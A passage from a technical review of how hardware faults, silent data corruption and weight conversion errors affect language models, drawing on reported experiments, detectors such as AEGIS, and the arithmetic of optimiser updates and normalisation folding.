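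The prompt also affects how much accuracy a model loses to faults. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, Phi's accuracy under faults rose from 78.46 to 81.76 per cent when the prompt contained ten worked examples instead of none, while its fault-free accuracy stayed roughly level.

The depth of the fault in the network made a smaller difference. With wrong calculations at the first token, Phi scored between 81.26 and 82.21 per cent on ARC when the fault was in any of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.16 and 80.39 when it was in one of the last three. The other models were also more sensitive to faults in their last three or four blocks. Huang and colleagues call the recovery from earlier faults self-correction. Later layers normalise the disturbed vector and add their own contributions, which can outweigh the error, whereas an error near the end goes almost straight into the logits. However,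 late faults lowered scores by only one or two points more than early ones, so early faults aren't harmless.

The type of matrix mattered more. In the last block, the down-projection was the most fragile. This is the second feed-forward matrix, which compresses a long vector back to the width of the residual stream. Faults there reduced BoolQ accuracy from 84.00 to 76.78 per cent for Phi, from 82.13 to 72.13 for DeepSeek and from 85.01 to 74.58 for Gemma. The matrix that expands the vector was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues think that expansion spreads an error thinly and compression concentrates it. This explanation is doubtful for wrong calculations, because their method alters a value after the matrix has already expanded or compressed the vector. It may matter more that the down-projection writes directly into the residual stream, while an error in the expanded vector must first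 pass through another matrix.

Huang and colleagues also noticed something closer to a language-specific fault. Under injected faults, the DeepSeek model could still write but sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the two main languages of its training data. A fault that slightly favours a Chinese token at one step can be enough to cause this, even if the weights for English are undamaged, because each further Chinese token makes the next more likely. The researchers mention the switch only in passing and don't connect it with particular weights or prompts.

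Their multilingual tests can't show whether flips harm some languages more than others. XCOPA covers many less common languages and gives two options per question, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The models averaged only 55.72 per cent without any fault. If a model already scores near chance in a language such as Haitian Creole, flips can't lower its accuracy much.

### Experts and the router

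In a mixture-of-experts model, a fault in one expert should directly affect only the tokens sent to it. Sun and colleagues compared a dense Llama 3.2 model with a community-built version that has eight experts and uses two per token. The mixture-of-experts version was more resilient in translation and question answering but slightly less resilient on multiple-choice tests. When it reads a whole prompt at once, about a quarter of the tokens pass through the faulty expert, and attention then carries the error to other tokens and to the routers of later layers. When it generates text, each new token has a good chance of avoiding the faulty expert.

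Huang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the mixture-of-experts model. Weight faults during prompt processing lowered the ARC score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE by 0.66 points and that of its dense relative by 1.38. This conflicts with Sun and colleagues' finding on multiple-choice tests. Each comparison uses a single pair of models that differ in more than their experts, so the disagreement may have little to do with experts.

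Router faults spread differently because they send tokens to the wrong experts, whose weights are intact. When Sun and colleagues injected weight faults only into routers, the choice of experts changed in 78.6 per cent of runs, and 47.4 per cent of those runs had at least one different token in the translation. Roughly 37 per cent of router faults therefore changed the text, but the two translation scores fell by only 2.1 and 1.8 per cent, so many of the changes must have been harmless or nearly harmless rewordings. Routers hold less than 0.1 per cent of the weights in the model that Huang and colleagues studied, so a random flip seldom hits one.

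### A damaged cache affects only some users

Faults outside the weights cause the most clearly confined damage. Serving software often receives requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to a chatbot. vLLM computes the keys and values for this shared prefix once, and every matching request reads the same copy. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped single bits in this copy while Qwen3-8B answered between 2 and 32 requests at a time. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions in a bf16 value.

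| Bit that flips | Requests with changed text | Trials ending in nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest fraction bit | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| Sign bit | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 45.0% | 0 of 150 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 of 150 |
| Highest exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |

For 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1 per cent of trials ended in nonsense. The text often changed but stayed coherent. In one case, the suggested names for an atom changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen", which are also correct. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how often the text differed from the original, not how often it was worse, and these rates can differ widely. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the cache, accuracy on ARC fell by only 0.23 to 0.78 points, although that test requires just one correct token.

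In 120 trials, two groups of requests with different prefixes ran together, with a bit flipped in one group's cache. Depending on the bit, the output changed for between 28 and 90 per cent of requests in that group and for none in the other. The error rate showed no sign of falling over 100 further requests, because the software kept reusing the damaged copy instead of recomputing it. One company's chatbot could therefore give odd answers while another company's, running on the same weights and the same machine, works normally. The fault would disappear when the software discarded the cached copy.

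In 1,797 of the 2,400 trials, the output changed for some requests in the affected group but not for others, although all of them used the same wrong number. An error of δ in a cached value reaches the output as α · δ, where α is the share of attention that the current token gives to that position. The error therefore has little effect on requests that give the damaged position little attention. In other requests the effect is larger, but the best token is far enough ahead to stay the best. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a single fault can affect particular inputs and leave others unchanged. But Yamamoto and Matsuura did not examine whether the changed requests had a subject or a type of wording in common. They tested two models of 8 billion weights each, flipped bits only in values and not in keys, and assumed that a flip can occur at any chosen location.

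### Most faults in the processor don't become wrong text

The experiments so far alter numbers that belong to the model. A GPU also holds memory addresses, counters and other bookkeeping, and a flip there can have quite different effects. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into individual GPU instructions while running six small models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. Each fault flipped a bit in a register, the small store that holds the numbers an instruction works on.

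On average, a single flip disturbed 21.7 per cent of runs, and many of these ended in a crash, usually because the program tried to use an invalid address. Flips in the lower bits crashed about 17 per cent of runs and silently changed the text in under 1 per cent. Flips in the top exponent bit were again the exception, silently changing the text in about 24 per cent of runs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Studies that alter only weights and activations miss the crashes, so they overstate wrong text as a share of a faulty chip's effects.

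Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors to their origin. Wrong numbers caused 89 per cent of them. In one example, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10^37. The other 11 per cent came from wrong but valid addresses, which made the program read the wrong data or store a correct result in the wrong place. Flipping bits in weights doesn't reproduce these address errors. They resemble a conversion error, in which every number is intact but some are in the wrong position, except that address errors normally last for one run.

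The layers most vulnerable to errors probably differ between models. Chai and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2 3B, nearly 30 per cent of the errors that appeared in the first layer changed the output, and the rate was much lower in the middle and later layers. In GPT-2 Large, the vulnerable layers were scattered through the network. Huang and colleagues had found the last blocks most vulnerable, but the two studies count different things, since Chai and colleagues treat any changed token as an error.

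The output matrix was the most sensitive component in all six models. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18 per cent of errors in that matrix changed the output. The figure was roughly 3 to 6 per cent for attention and feed-forward parts across the models, and under 2 per cent for normalisation. Tracing GPU instructions is slow, so Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage from each dataset. We can use their results to estimate how likely a fault is to have an effect, but not which subjects it would affect.

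### Bits chosen to do harm

Some researchers search for the most damaging bits to find out what an attacker might achieve. In *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), flipping one selected bit reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from between 53 and 77 per cent to zero in all seven bf16 models. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so a score of zero suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers. Most of the integer versions collapsed as well. Quantised models can therefore contain harmful bits, but their resilience to random flips means that these bits are rare.

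In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped selected bits one at a time and examined the models' answers to 1,140 questions from 57 subjects, as well as their scores. Many of the flips had little effect, but others made the model repeatedly give the same output, such as a line break, a blank or the letter "A". For Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the 64 bits in one set each made more than half of all answers identical while lowering accuracy by less than a tenth.

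Such a model's bias affects all subjects, but the fault may seem narrow. The model would do well on questions whose correct option is "A" and worse on the rest, and a small sample of questions might make one subject look damaged. The previous section described a similar case, in which a ruined model's worst outputs happened to include many words about marine life.

In a small study, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that flipping particular single bits caused factual errors. Their measurements look more like general decline than a narrow effect on facts, because accuracy and text quality fell together and perplexity rose. They also describe the test groups as undergoing "500-bit flip units", which makes it difficult to attribute the result to one bit.

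### What average scores can't show

Suppose a researcher tests 100 faults on the same 1,000 questions and finds that accuracy falls by two percentage points. At least four patterns would give that result.

- Two of the faults make the model fail every question, and the other 98 do nothing.
- Every fault spoils the same 20 questions, which were the ones the model was least sure about.
- Each fault spoils a different 20 questions, scattered over all subjects.
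- Each fault spoils 20 questions on one subject, and the subject depends on which weight is damaged.

Only the last pattern would mean that corrupted weights cause errors localised by subject. The evidence on exponent bits suggests that the first pattern accounts for much of the measured loss, and the second probably contributes too. If a model prefers token *a* to token *b*, a fault reverses the choice only if it pushes the gap between their logits, z_a − z_b, below zero. A slight disturbance of the whole network therefore changes answers only where the gap is small. The affected questions could seem to have something in common, such as being difficult or about obscure people, even if they do not depend on any particular weight.

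A researcher would have to keep one fault in place, record the result for every question, and repeat this with other faults to tell these patterns apart. Sun and colleagues used a fixed random seed so that the same set of fault positions would recur. Their raw records may therefore contain some of this information, but they published averages by task, as did Huang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues kept each fault in place across 57 subjects, but they reported how often the most common answer occurred over all the questions, not how accuracy changed in each subject. With 20 questions per subject, they could have detected the loss of a whole subject, but probably not the loss of a single fact.

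Another limitation is where the faults were injected. Sun and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues in their main tests, injected weight faults only inside the transformer blocks, and Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded the embedding table and the output matrix. These tables contain the rows that belong to single tokens, where a flipped bit has the best chance of affecting one word and nothing else. The experiments show that random damage to the shared layers usually has no visible effect or a broad one, but they hardly test damage to these rows.

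## Do faulty chips leave lasting damage in trained weights?

Faulty chips leave lasting changes in trained weights, but nobody has properly tested whether such a change has made a model fail on one word, subject or language. The weight faults in the previous section occurred in finished models, so reloading the checkpoint would have removed them. When a chip produces a wrong result during training, the optimiser uses it to update the weights, and the checkpoint saves the altered weights for every user of the model.

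### How a chip returns a wrong number without an error signal

A processor does arithmetic correctly only if its electrical signals reach the right value before the next clock tick. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of permanent defect that prevent this. A point in the circuit may be stuck at 0 or 1, or a worn or badly made part may pass its signal on too slowly, so the next part picks up a wrong value. A slow part may cause errors only at certain voltages or clock speeds.

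Many of these defects develop with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the Chinese company ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 per cent appeared about a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

Error-correcting memory can't catch a wrong calculation, because its check bits only show whether a number has changed since it was stored. If a multiplier returns 6.5 instead of 6, the memory computes check bits for 6.5, and they match at every later reading. In ByteDance's defective GPUs, memory error counts did not correlate with the wrong results, and temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

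Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of their cases, but another ByteDance team found a memory fault. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one bit of a stored intermediate value flipped between two stages of a training step. Error-correcting memory should repair this kind of error, but it did not respond.

The errors are also intermittent. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the chip occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors occurred only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, so a faulty chip can pass a test that uses other numbers. In Zheng and colleagues' evaluation, standard diagnostic tools caught only 30 per cent of the defective GPUs.

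### How often this happens

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, and that Google encountered such disruptions every week or two while training its Gemini models.

Newer reports count defective chips. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that used to be the main concern. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a similar estimate for Google's machines, around 1,000 defective chips per million, and treats its counts as a lower bound. More factory testing has not helped much. These figures are a poor guide to how often errors occur, because defective chips vary so much. When Zheng and colleagues reran the work that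 had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million attempts.

Lei and colleagues have the most useful count of faulty-chip incidents during training. They ran a detector on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. At this rate, a three-month run on 10,000 GPUs without a detector would have about eleven incidents, most of them unnoticed, so faulty chips have probably left some trace in the weights of many large models.

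### One wrong gradient on its way into a weight

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. The loss measures how poor the predictions are, and is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss.

The common optimiser AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight θ: *m* for recent gradients and *v* for their squares. With the settings in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption*, and leaving out weight decay and a correction for the first steps, the update is

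m_t = 0.9 m_(t−1) + 0.1 g_t

v_t = 0.999 v_(t−1) + 0.001 g_t²

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here g is the gradient, η the learning rate and ε a tiny constant.

Suppose a weight's gradients are normally about 0.001 in size with varying signs, so that *m* is near zero and *v* is about 0.000001. A faulty chip then returns a gradient of 1. This raises *m* to 0.1 and *v* to about 0.001, so √*v* is about 0.032 and the weight moves by 3.2 times the learning rate. A steady, correct gradient would move it by one learning rate. A much larger wrong gradient would move the weight about as far as the gradient of 1 did, because *m* and √*v* would grow in proportion.

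The error continues to affect the weight after that step, though. Because *m* shrinks by only a tenth per step, the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction, by about 32 times the learning rate in total. *v* also stays too large, so the weight learns at less than half its normal speed for about 5,800 steps.

Most training runs also clip gradients. If the combined length of all the gradients exceeds a threshold, the software scales them all down by the same factor. This limits the wrong gradient but also shrinks the correct ones, so for one step the other weights move mainly on momentum. If the length overflows to infinity, the scaling factor becomes zero and that step's training data has no effect. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* found that without clipping, *v* could become infinite, which stopped the affected weights from learning.

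Whether later training repairs a damaged weight depends on how much that weight affects the loss. In the simplest case, the loss near the best value θ* is ½a(θ − θ*)², where *a* is the curvature, and each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight's remaining error by (1 − ηa). If *a* is large, the weight soon returns to θ*. If *a* is zero, it never returns, but the error doesn't raise the loss.

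Training repairs weights more slowly if they matter only for rare inputs. If only one token in a million depends on a weight, *a* is a million times smaller than if every token did, and repair takes about a million times longer. AdamW partly offsets this by taking relatively larger steps where gradients are small. Still, damage to a rare word's weights could plausibly outlast training, as could any damage near the end of a run.

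### Fifteen faulty servers

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 defective servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation. The healthy servers produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

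To measure individual errors, Ma and colleagues compared the output of every attention and feed-forward part on a faulty server with the output from a healthy one, then overwrote the faulty output with the healthy one. Twelve servers made errors in this test. The worst computed 2.9 per cent of its attention values incorrectly in the forward pass, while several computed fewer than one in 100 million incorrectly. The errors often came in bursts, and some values were off by more than a hundred times the correct value.

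They then measured the effect on whole training steps. Errors could build up within a step, but the faulty server received a copy of the healthy weights after each step. The error in the gradient was never more than 5.1 per cent of the true gradient's length.

In the last comparison, no errors were corrected. The pre-training loss curves were nearly identical to those from healthy servers, yet the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy servers' weights. One server made no errors for 450 steps, after which its weights quickly began to drift. On most servers, the weights drifted at similar speeds, although error rates differed enormously. The errors therefore seem to start the drift, and training then amplifies it, because slightly different weights produce slightly different gradients.

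Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, separately on six question-answering tasks. This table gives percentages for three of the tasks. The control is a healthy server that received the training data in a different order.

| Measure | CosmosQA (reading) | MathQA | OpenBookQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, healthy server | 90.79 | 37.22 | 83.80 |
| Accuracy, control | 89.50 | 38.83 | 86.30 |
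| Accuracy, faulty servers | 89.74 to 90.79, and one at 0 | 34.47 to 38.63 | 83.40 to 87.10 |
| Changed answers, control | 6.70 | 56.75 | 18.70 |
| Most changed answers on a faulty server | 6.23, apart from the one at 0 | 42.24 | 17.40 |

Apart from the ruined run, a faulty server changed fewer answers than a new data order did. On MathQA, it could change two answers in five while leaving the accuracy about the same. Comparing a few answers from two models would therefore be a poor way to look for hardware damage.

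The ruined run's loss spiked near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Loss also spiked on two other servers midway through the same task, but their models ended up normal. The ruined model's score of zero looks more like a general collapse than the loss of one ability, as do the zero scores after deliberately chosen bit flips, but Ma and colleagues report no other test of this model. The same server produced normal models for the other two tasks in the table.

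Each model in this study trained entirely on one faulty server. In a large cluster, correct results from thousands of other chips would dilute the errors, but the run would also last much longer.

### Damage from controlled faults

Real defects can't be switched on and off, so three studies from 2026 injected faults deliberately. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption*, from the Technical University of Berlin, flipped bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while faults in the backward pass could do lasting harm.

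The loss depended heavily on how often faults occurred. Without faults, the smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. With faults in the backward pass at every step, the loss was 7.38. It was 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand. In a test of many fault positions, the final weights always differed from those of the fault-free run, even when the loss was the same.

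In longer runs of 10,000 steps, faults began about once every hundred steps and lasted up to five steps. The largest model finished with a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. These runs are stress tests, since real faults are far rarer.

Tyagi and colleagues used more realistic faults. They simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights, in 7,664 complete runs. The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model in three number formats, as percentages of runs. A run counts as changed if its final perplexity differed by more than 1 per cent from the fault-free value of 28.54.

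| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| bf16 | 66.8 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient because nearly all of its runs that didn't crash were normal, although it also crashed most often. For someone worried about hidden damage, a crash is the better outcome because a crashed run cannot end up in a released model.

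Faults that occurred in up to one in every hundred training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. When a fault occurred at every step in float16, the median run still reached a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192.4 or higher. In some runs, the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. Tyagi and colleagues call this "gradual drift" and attribute it mainly to small errors in the gradients passed backwards between layers.

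Errors in the weight gradients did little harm. Tyagi and colleagues partly credit the averaging of gradients over all GPUs, which divides one GPU's error by 16. That explanation seems incomplete, because an error in an earlier calculation also reaches the weights through averaged gradients. The number of weights affected may matter more, since one wrong value passed between layers can corrupt the gradients of many weights.

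*TrainSDC* corrupted 100,000 values at a time in one part of one layer, at 1 per cent of training steps, in two models of about 130 million weights. It measured both the largest rise in loss during training and the rise that remained at the end. Wrong attention values and feed-forward outputs caused large jumps in loss that mostly faded. Wrong queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest rise at the end. Attention proportions always lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong query can't send an enormous number through the network, but it can make the model attend to the wrong tokens, and the weights then adjust to that.

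### Detectors that run during training

The check that takes the least compute skips a training step if the loss is infinite or "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. It misses most real faults. Even monitoring the loss and gradient size for unusual values caught only 25 per cent of the defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation.

A checksum tests the arithmetic directly. If C = AB, the sum of each row of C must equal the matching entry in the product of A and the vector of B's row sums. For example, suppose A is the single row (2, 3) and B has the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). Then C is (17, 14), which sums to 31. The row sums of B are 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31.

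In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues therefore tried checksums in 32-bit arithmetic, but these regularly flagged only one of their 15 faulty servers. Lei and colleagues' detector, AEGIS, takes the sums from the GPU's 32-bit intermediate results, before the GPU rounds them to 16 bits. Training software often calculates the same values twice to save memory, so AEGIS also compares the two results, which takes little extra computation.

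AEGIS slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86 per cent. In a separate test, it identified all eight faulty machines, while the vendor's diagnostics found two. It is known to have missed one faulty GPU in production, whose error occurred outside the transformer blocks. The embedding and output tables, in which each row corresponds to a single token, are also outside those blocks.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption* proposes monitoring the size of the weight updates and repeating any training step where it jumps. This took about 1 per cent more time and brought the loss back to its fault-free level. *TrainSDC* calculates queries and keys twice and compares the size of layer outputs across GPUs. It also multiplies gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass, so that a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink a value than enlarge it. The method slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent and kept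 the loss almost at its fault-free level.

Both studies switched off the injected fault when they repeated a step. Lei and colleagues traced all their incidents to permanent defects, which may cause the same error again when a step is repeated, so the published recovery results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### From different weights to a localised defect

Networks with different weights can behave identically. Swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes many stored numbers but no outputs. Two training runs on healthy chips also end with different weights if the data comes in a different order. The weight drift that Ma and colleagues measured therefore shows that the faulty chip changed the course of training, but not that it made the model worse.

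A model can have a localised defect even if its loss curve looks normal. If a group of tokens makes up a fraction *f* of the text and the loss on that group rises by ΔL, the average loss rises by *f* · ΔL. For example, if damage makes a name 22,000 times less likely where it belongs, the loss on that token rises by 10. If the name occurs once per million tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. The loss in fault-free runs of the smallest Berlin model varied by about 0.002, so a rise this small would go unnoticed.

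The optimiser makes it hard for a single error to do this much harm to one token. One of Lei and colleagues' faulty GPUs produced errors in groups of four neighbouring entries. If such a group fell in one token's output row, the example above would shift each of the four weights by about 0.006 at a learning rate of 0.0002, the peak for the largest Berlin model. If the activations they multiply are around 1, the token's logit changes by at most 0.026, which changes its probability by about 3 per cent in relative terms. A serious defect would need many errors in the same row or unusually large activations. A permanent hardware fault could cause repeated errors, but the faulty unit also works on many other matrices, so broad damage seems more likely.

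Tyagi and colleagues came closest to testing narrow abilities. They tested the larger GPT-2 models on filling in missing words in children's books, with separate scores for common nouns and names, and on working out what pronouns refer to. Models whose loss had recovered or looked normal throughout still scored below the fault-free baseline, which suggests that perplexity can miss real damage. But the decline affected both tests, and Tyagi and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between fault-free runs. In Ma and colleagues' study, the control gained 2.5 points on OpenBookQA just from a new data order.

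None of the four studies compares languages, school subjects or individual rare tokens after corrupted training. *TrainSDC* had suitable data for such a comparison. With ten wrong values per injection, its corrupted and fault-free Llama models differed on the most likely token at 5.8 per cent of 614,400 test positions, but the paper doesn't say which tokens these were. The model's perplexity was also roughly 230, judging by the paper's loss and perplexity figures, so it had probably learned too little to have many narrow abilities to lose.

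A better experiment would start from one checkpoint of a capable model and continue training several times on the same data. One run would receive a realistic hardware fault. The others would receive a harmless change at the same step, such as a flip of the lowest bit of one weight, to start the same kind of drift without the damage. For each token, language and subject *g*, the researcher would then calculate

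E_g = L_g(faulty run) − average of L_g(harmless runs)

where L_g is the loss on unseen text from that group. A localised defect would appear as a large E_g for a few groups, well outside the spread of the harmless runs, with values near zero elsewhere. The researcher would have to confirm it on fresh text. Among 10,000 groups, about ten would pass a one-in-a-thousand threshold by chance. Repeating the experiment with faults in different places, including the embedding and output tables, would show whether the location of the fault determines what the model loses.

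## What goes wrong when sound weights are converted or loaded incorrectly?

Incorrect conversion or loading usually degrades everything a model writes, with effects ranging from a slight loss of quality to nonsense. Narrow defects also occur, mostly when the error affects only some rows of a table, later positions in a long text, or how a tokenizer splits certain strings.

Many faults arise because two programs follow different conventions, even though each is correct on its own. A publisher releases a checkpoint with a tokenizer, a settings file and usually some code that reads them correctly. llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, uses its own file format, GGUF, so someone first has to convert each checkpoint. vLLM can load GGUF files too, but some of its conventions differ from llama.cpp's.

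### What each step can break

In some libraries the rows of a weight matrix correspond to inputs, and in others to outputs, so a converter often has to transpose the matrix. If it doesn't, a rectangular matrix has the wrong shape and the program stops with an error. A square matrix loads without an error, but the layer then computes Wᵀx instead of Wx, which usually bears little resemblance to the correct output.

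The harm depends on how many layers have the error. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted conversion faults in vision models. In one test they reversed convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that a vision model slides over an image, because libraries also store these in different orientations. Reversing a single layer lowered an object detector's normal score of 0.38 by 0.05 in one case and 0.09 in another, while reversing six layers lowered it to 0.08. Putting one layer's input channels in the wrong order, or exchanging two neighbouring blocks, lowered the score of a segmentation model (which labels every pixel of an image) by between 1 and 8 per cent. These models have connections that carry earlier results past a bad layer, as the residual stream does in a language model. This is probably why an error in one layer can cause only a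 mild decline, while the same error in many layers ruins the model.

Attention heads have an order too. For Google's Gemma 3 models, vLLM merges the query, key and value matrices into one, splits the result into three pieces by length, and then splits each piece into heads by taking consecutive runs of numbers. If a file listed the first number of every head, then the second number of every head, and so on, each head would receive a mixture of all of them. If this happened in every layer, the model would fail completely. Changing the order of whole heads is harmless if the converter does it consistently in all the attention matrices, because the model adds the heads' results together.

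Most current models encode token positions with rotary position encoding (RoPE). The software groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With four numbers, some programs pair neighbours, (1, 2) and (3, 4), and others pair across the two halves, (1, 3) and (2, 4). If a program uses the wrong pairing for a model's weights, the match score (dot product) between a query and a key at the same position is still correct because both rotate by the same amount, but scores between different positions are wrong. The model should therefore handle a one-token prompt correctly and then go wrong within a few words, which a user would see as total failure.

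Some models, including Gemma 3, use one table for both the input embeddings and the output rows. When vLLM loads a Gemma 3 file, it skips any separate output matrix and computes the logits from the embedding table. A program written to load a separate matrix might find none and leave random numbers in its place, and the model would then write random tokens. Using one table for a model that has two would break it just as badly. In a shared table, one damaged row would affect its token both as input and as output.

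The effect of a missing matrix elsewhere is harder to predict. Some loaders fill the gap with random numbers and only print a warning, and the result could be anything from mild decline to nonsense, depending on the layer. A strict loader rejects the file, which is better than running a model with random weights, even though it can also reject an intact file. For example, Myric warns in *GLM 4.7 Flash APEX GGUF* that older versions of llama.cpp stop with a message that they expected 868 tensors (blocks of weights) and got 862. That file is intact, but the old versions don't recognise an extra component for drafting upcoming tokens.

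Vocabulary mismatches are the most likely to cause narrow defects. If a converter dropped row 190,000 of M2's embedding table, each later token, including the singer's name, would get its neighbour's row, but 95 per cent of the vocabulary would be unaffected. Tokenizers commonly give low numbers to frequent pieces of text, so the error would mostly affect rarer ones.

Li and colleagues introduced an even narrower fault by swapping three pairs of object classes in the last layer. If the rows for "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the model labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, while its other labels stay the same.

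### Folding a normalisation layer into the next matrix

Normalisation is easy to get wrong because its learned weights can correctly sit in either of two places. LayerNorm, a common kind, subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a standardised vector x̂. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ_i and adds a learned bias β_i. If the next layer has matrix W and bias b, its output is

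y = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This is the same as multiplying by diag(γ), a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

y = W·diag(γ)·x̂ + (Wβ + b) = W′x̂ + b′

with W′ = W·diag(γ) and b′ = b + Wβ. A converter can therefore store W′ and b′ and leave the normalisation step to compute only x̂. TransformerLens' *further comments* give this derivation. TransformerLens is a software library for studying what happens inside language models, and it folds weights in this way to make the remaining calculation easier to analyse.

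The two versions are identical in exact arithmetic. In bf16, rounding W′ can change each weight by up to 0.4 per cent, which rarely matters. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that in mixture-of-experts models a small error can send a token to a different expert. For Mixtral in 16-bit arithmetic, the logit errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The page advises users to skip the processing if this is a problem.

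If γ has already been folded into the weights W and the loader still applies it, the layer computes W·diag(γ²)·x̂, so entry i of x̂ counts γ_i times as much as it should. For example, suppose there are no biases, x̂ is (1, −1, 1, −1), γ is (1, 1, 0.1, 4) and one row of W is (2, 1, 5, 1) before folding. That row's output should be −2.5 but is −14.95, mostly because the fourth entry contributes −16 instead of −4.

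| Entry | γ | Correct contribution | Contribution with γ applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | −16 |
| Total | | −2.5 | −14.95 |

The entries where γ is 1 are unaffected, but the third shrinks almost to zero and the fourth becomes much larger than the rest. If LayerNorm's bias also stays in place, the model adds it twice, the second time multiplied by γ.

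The consequences depend on how much γ varies. Suppose the error affects only the last normalisation step, just before the output matrix. If every γ_i had the same value *g*, all the logits would be too large or too small by a factor of *g*, which would change the model's confidence but not its most likely token. If γ varies, the logits that change most belong to tokens whose output rows rely on the distorted dimensions. A double scaling there could therefore harm some words much more than others, while the same error in every layer would probably ruin the model.

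### Centring, and why an interpretability result can change

TransformerLens can also centre weights by subtracting averages that don't affect the model's predictions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from every vector that a layer reads, so adding the same number to all entries of the residual stream doesn't change LayerNorm's output. The library can therefore remove that common part from every matrix that writes to the stream. It can also subtract the average output row ū from every output row u_k. Each logit then becomes h·u_k − h·ū, and since h·ū is the same for all tokens, the softmax gives the same probabilities.

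The first kind of centring is wrong for models that use RMSNorm, which divides by the root-mean-square size without subtracting the mean. LayerNorm turns both (3, 1) and its centred version, (1, −1), into (1, −1). With RMSNorm, centring changes the output from about (1.34, 0.45) to (1, −1). According to the folding instructions in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, users should therefore switch centring off for RMSNorm.

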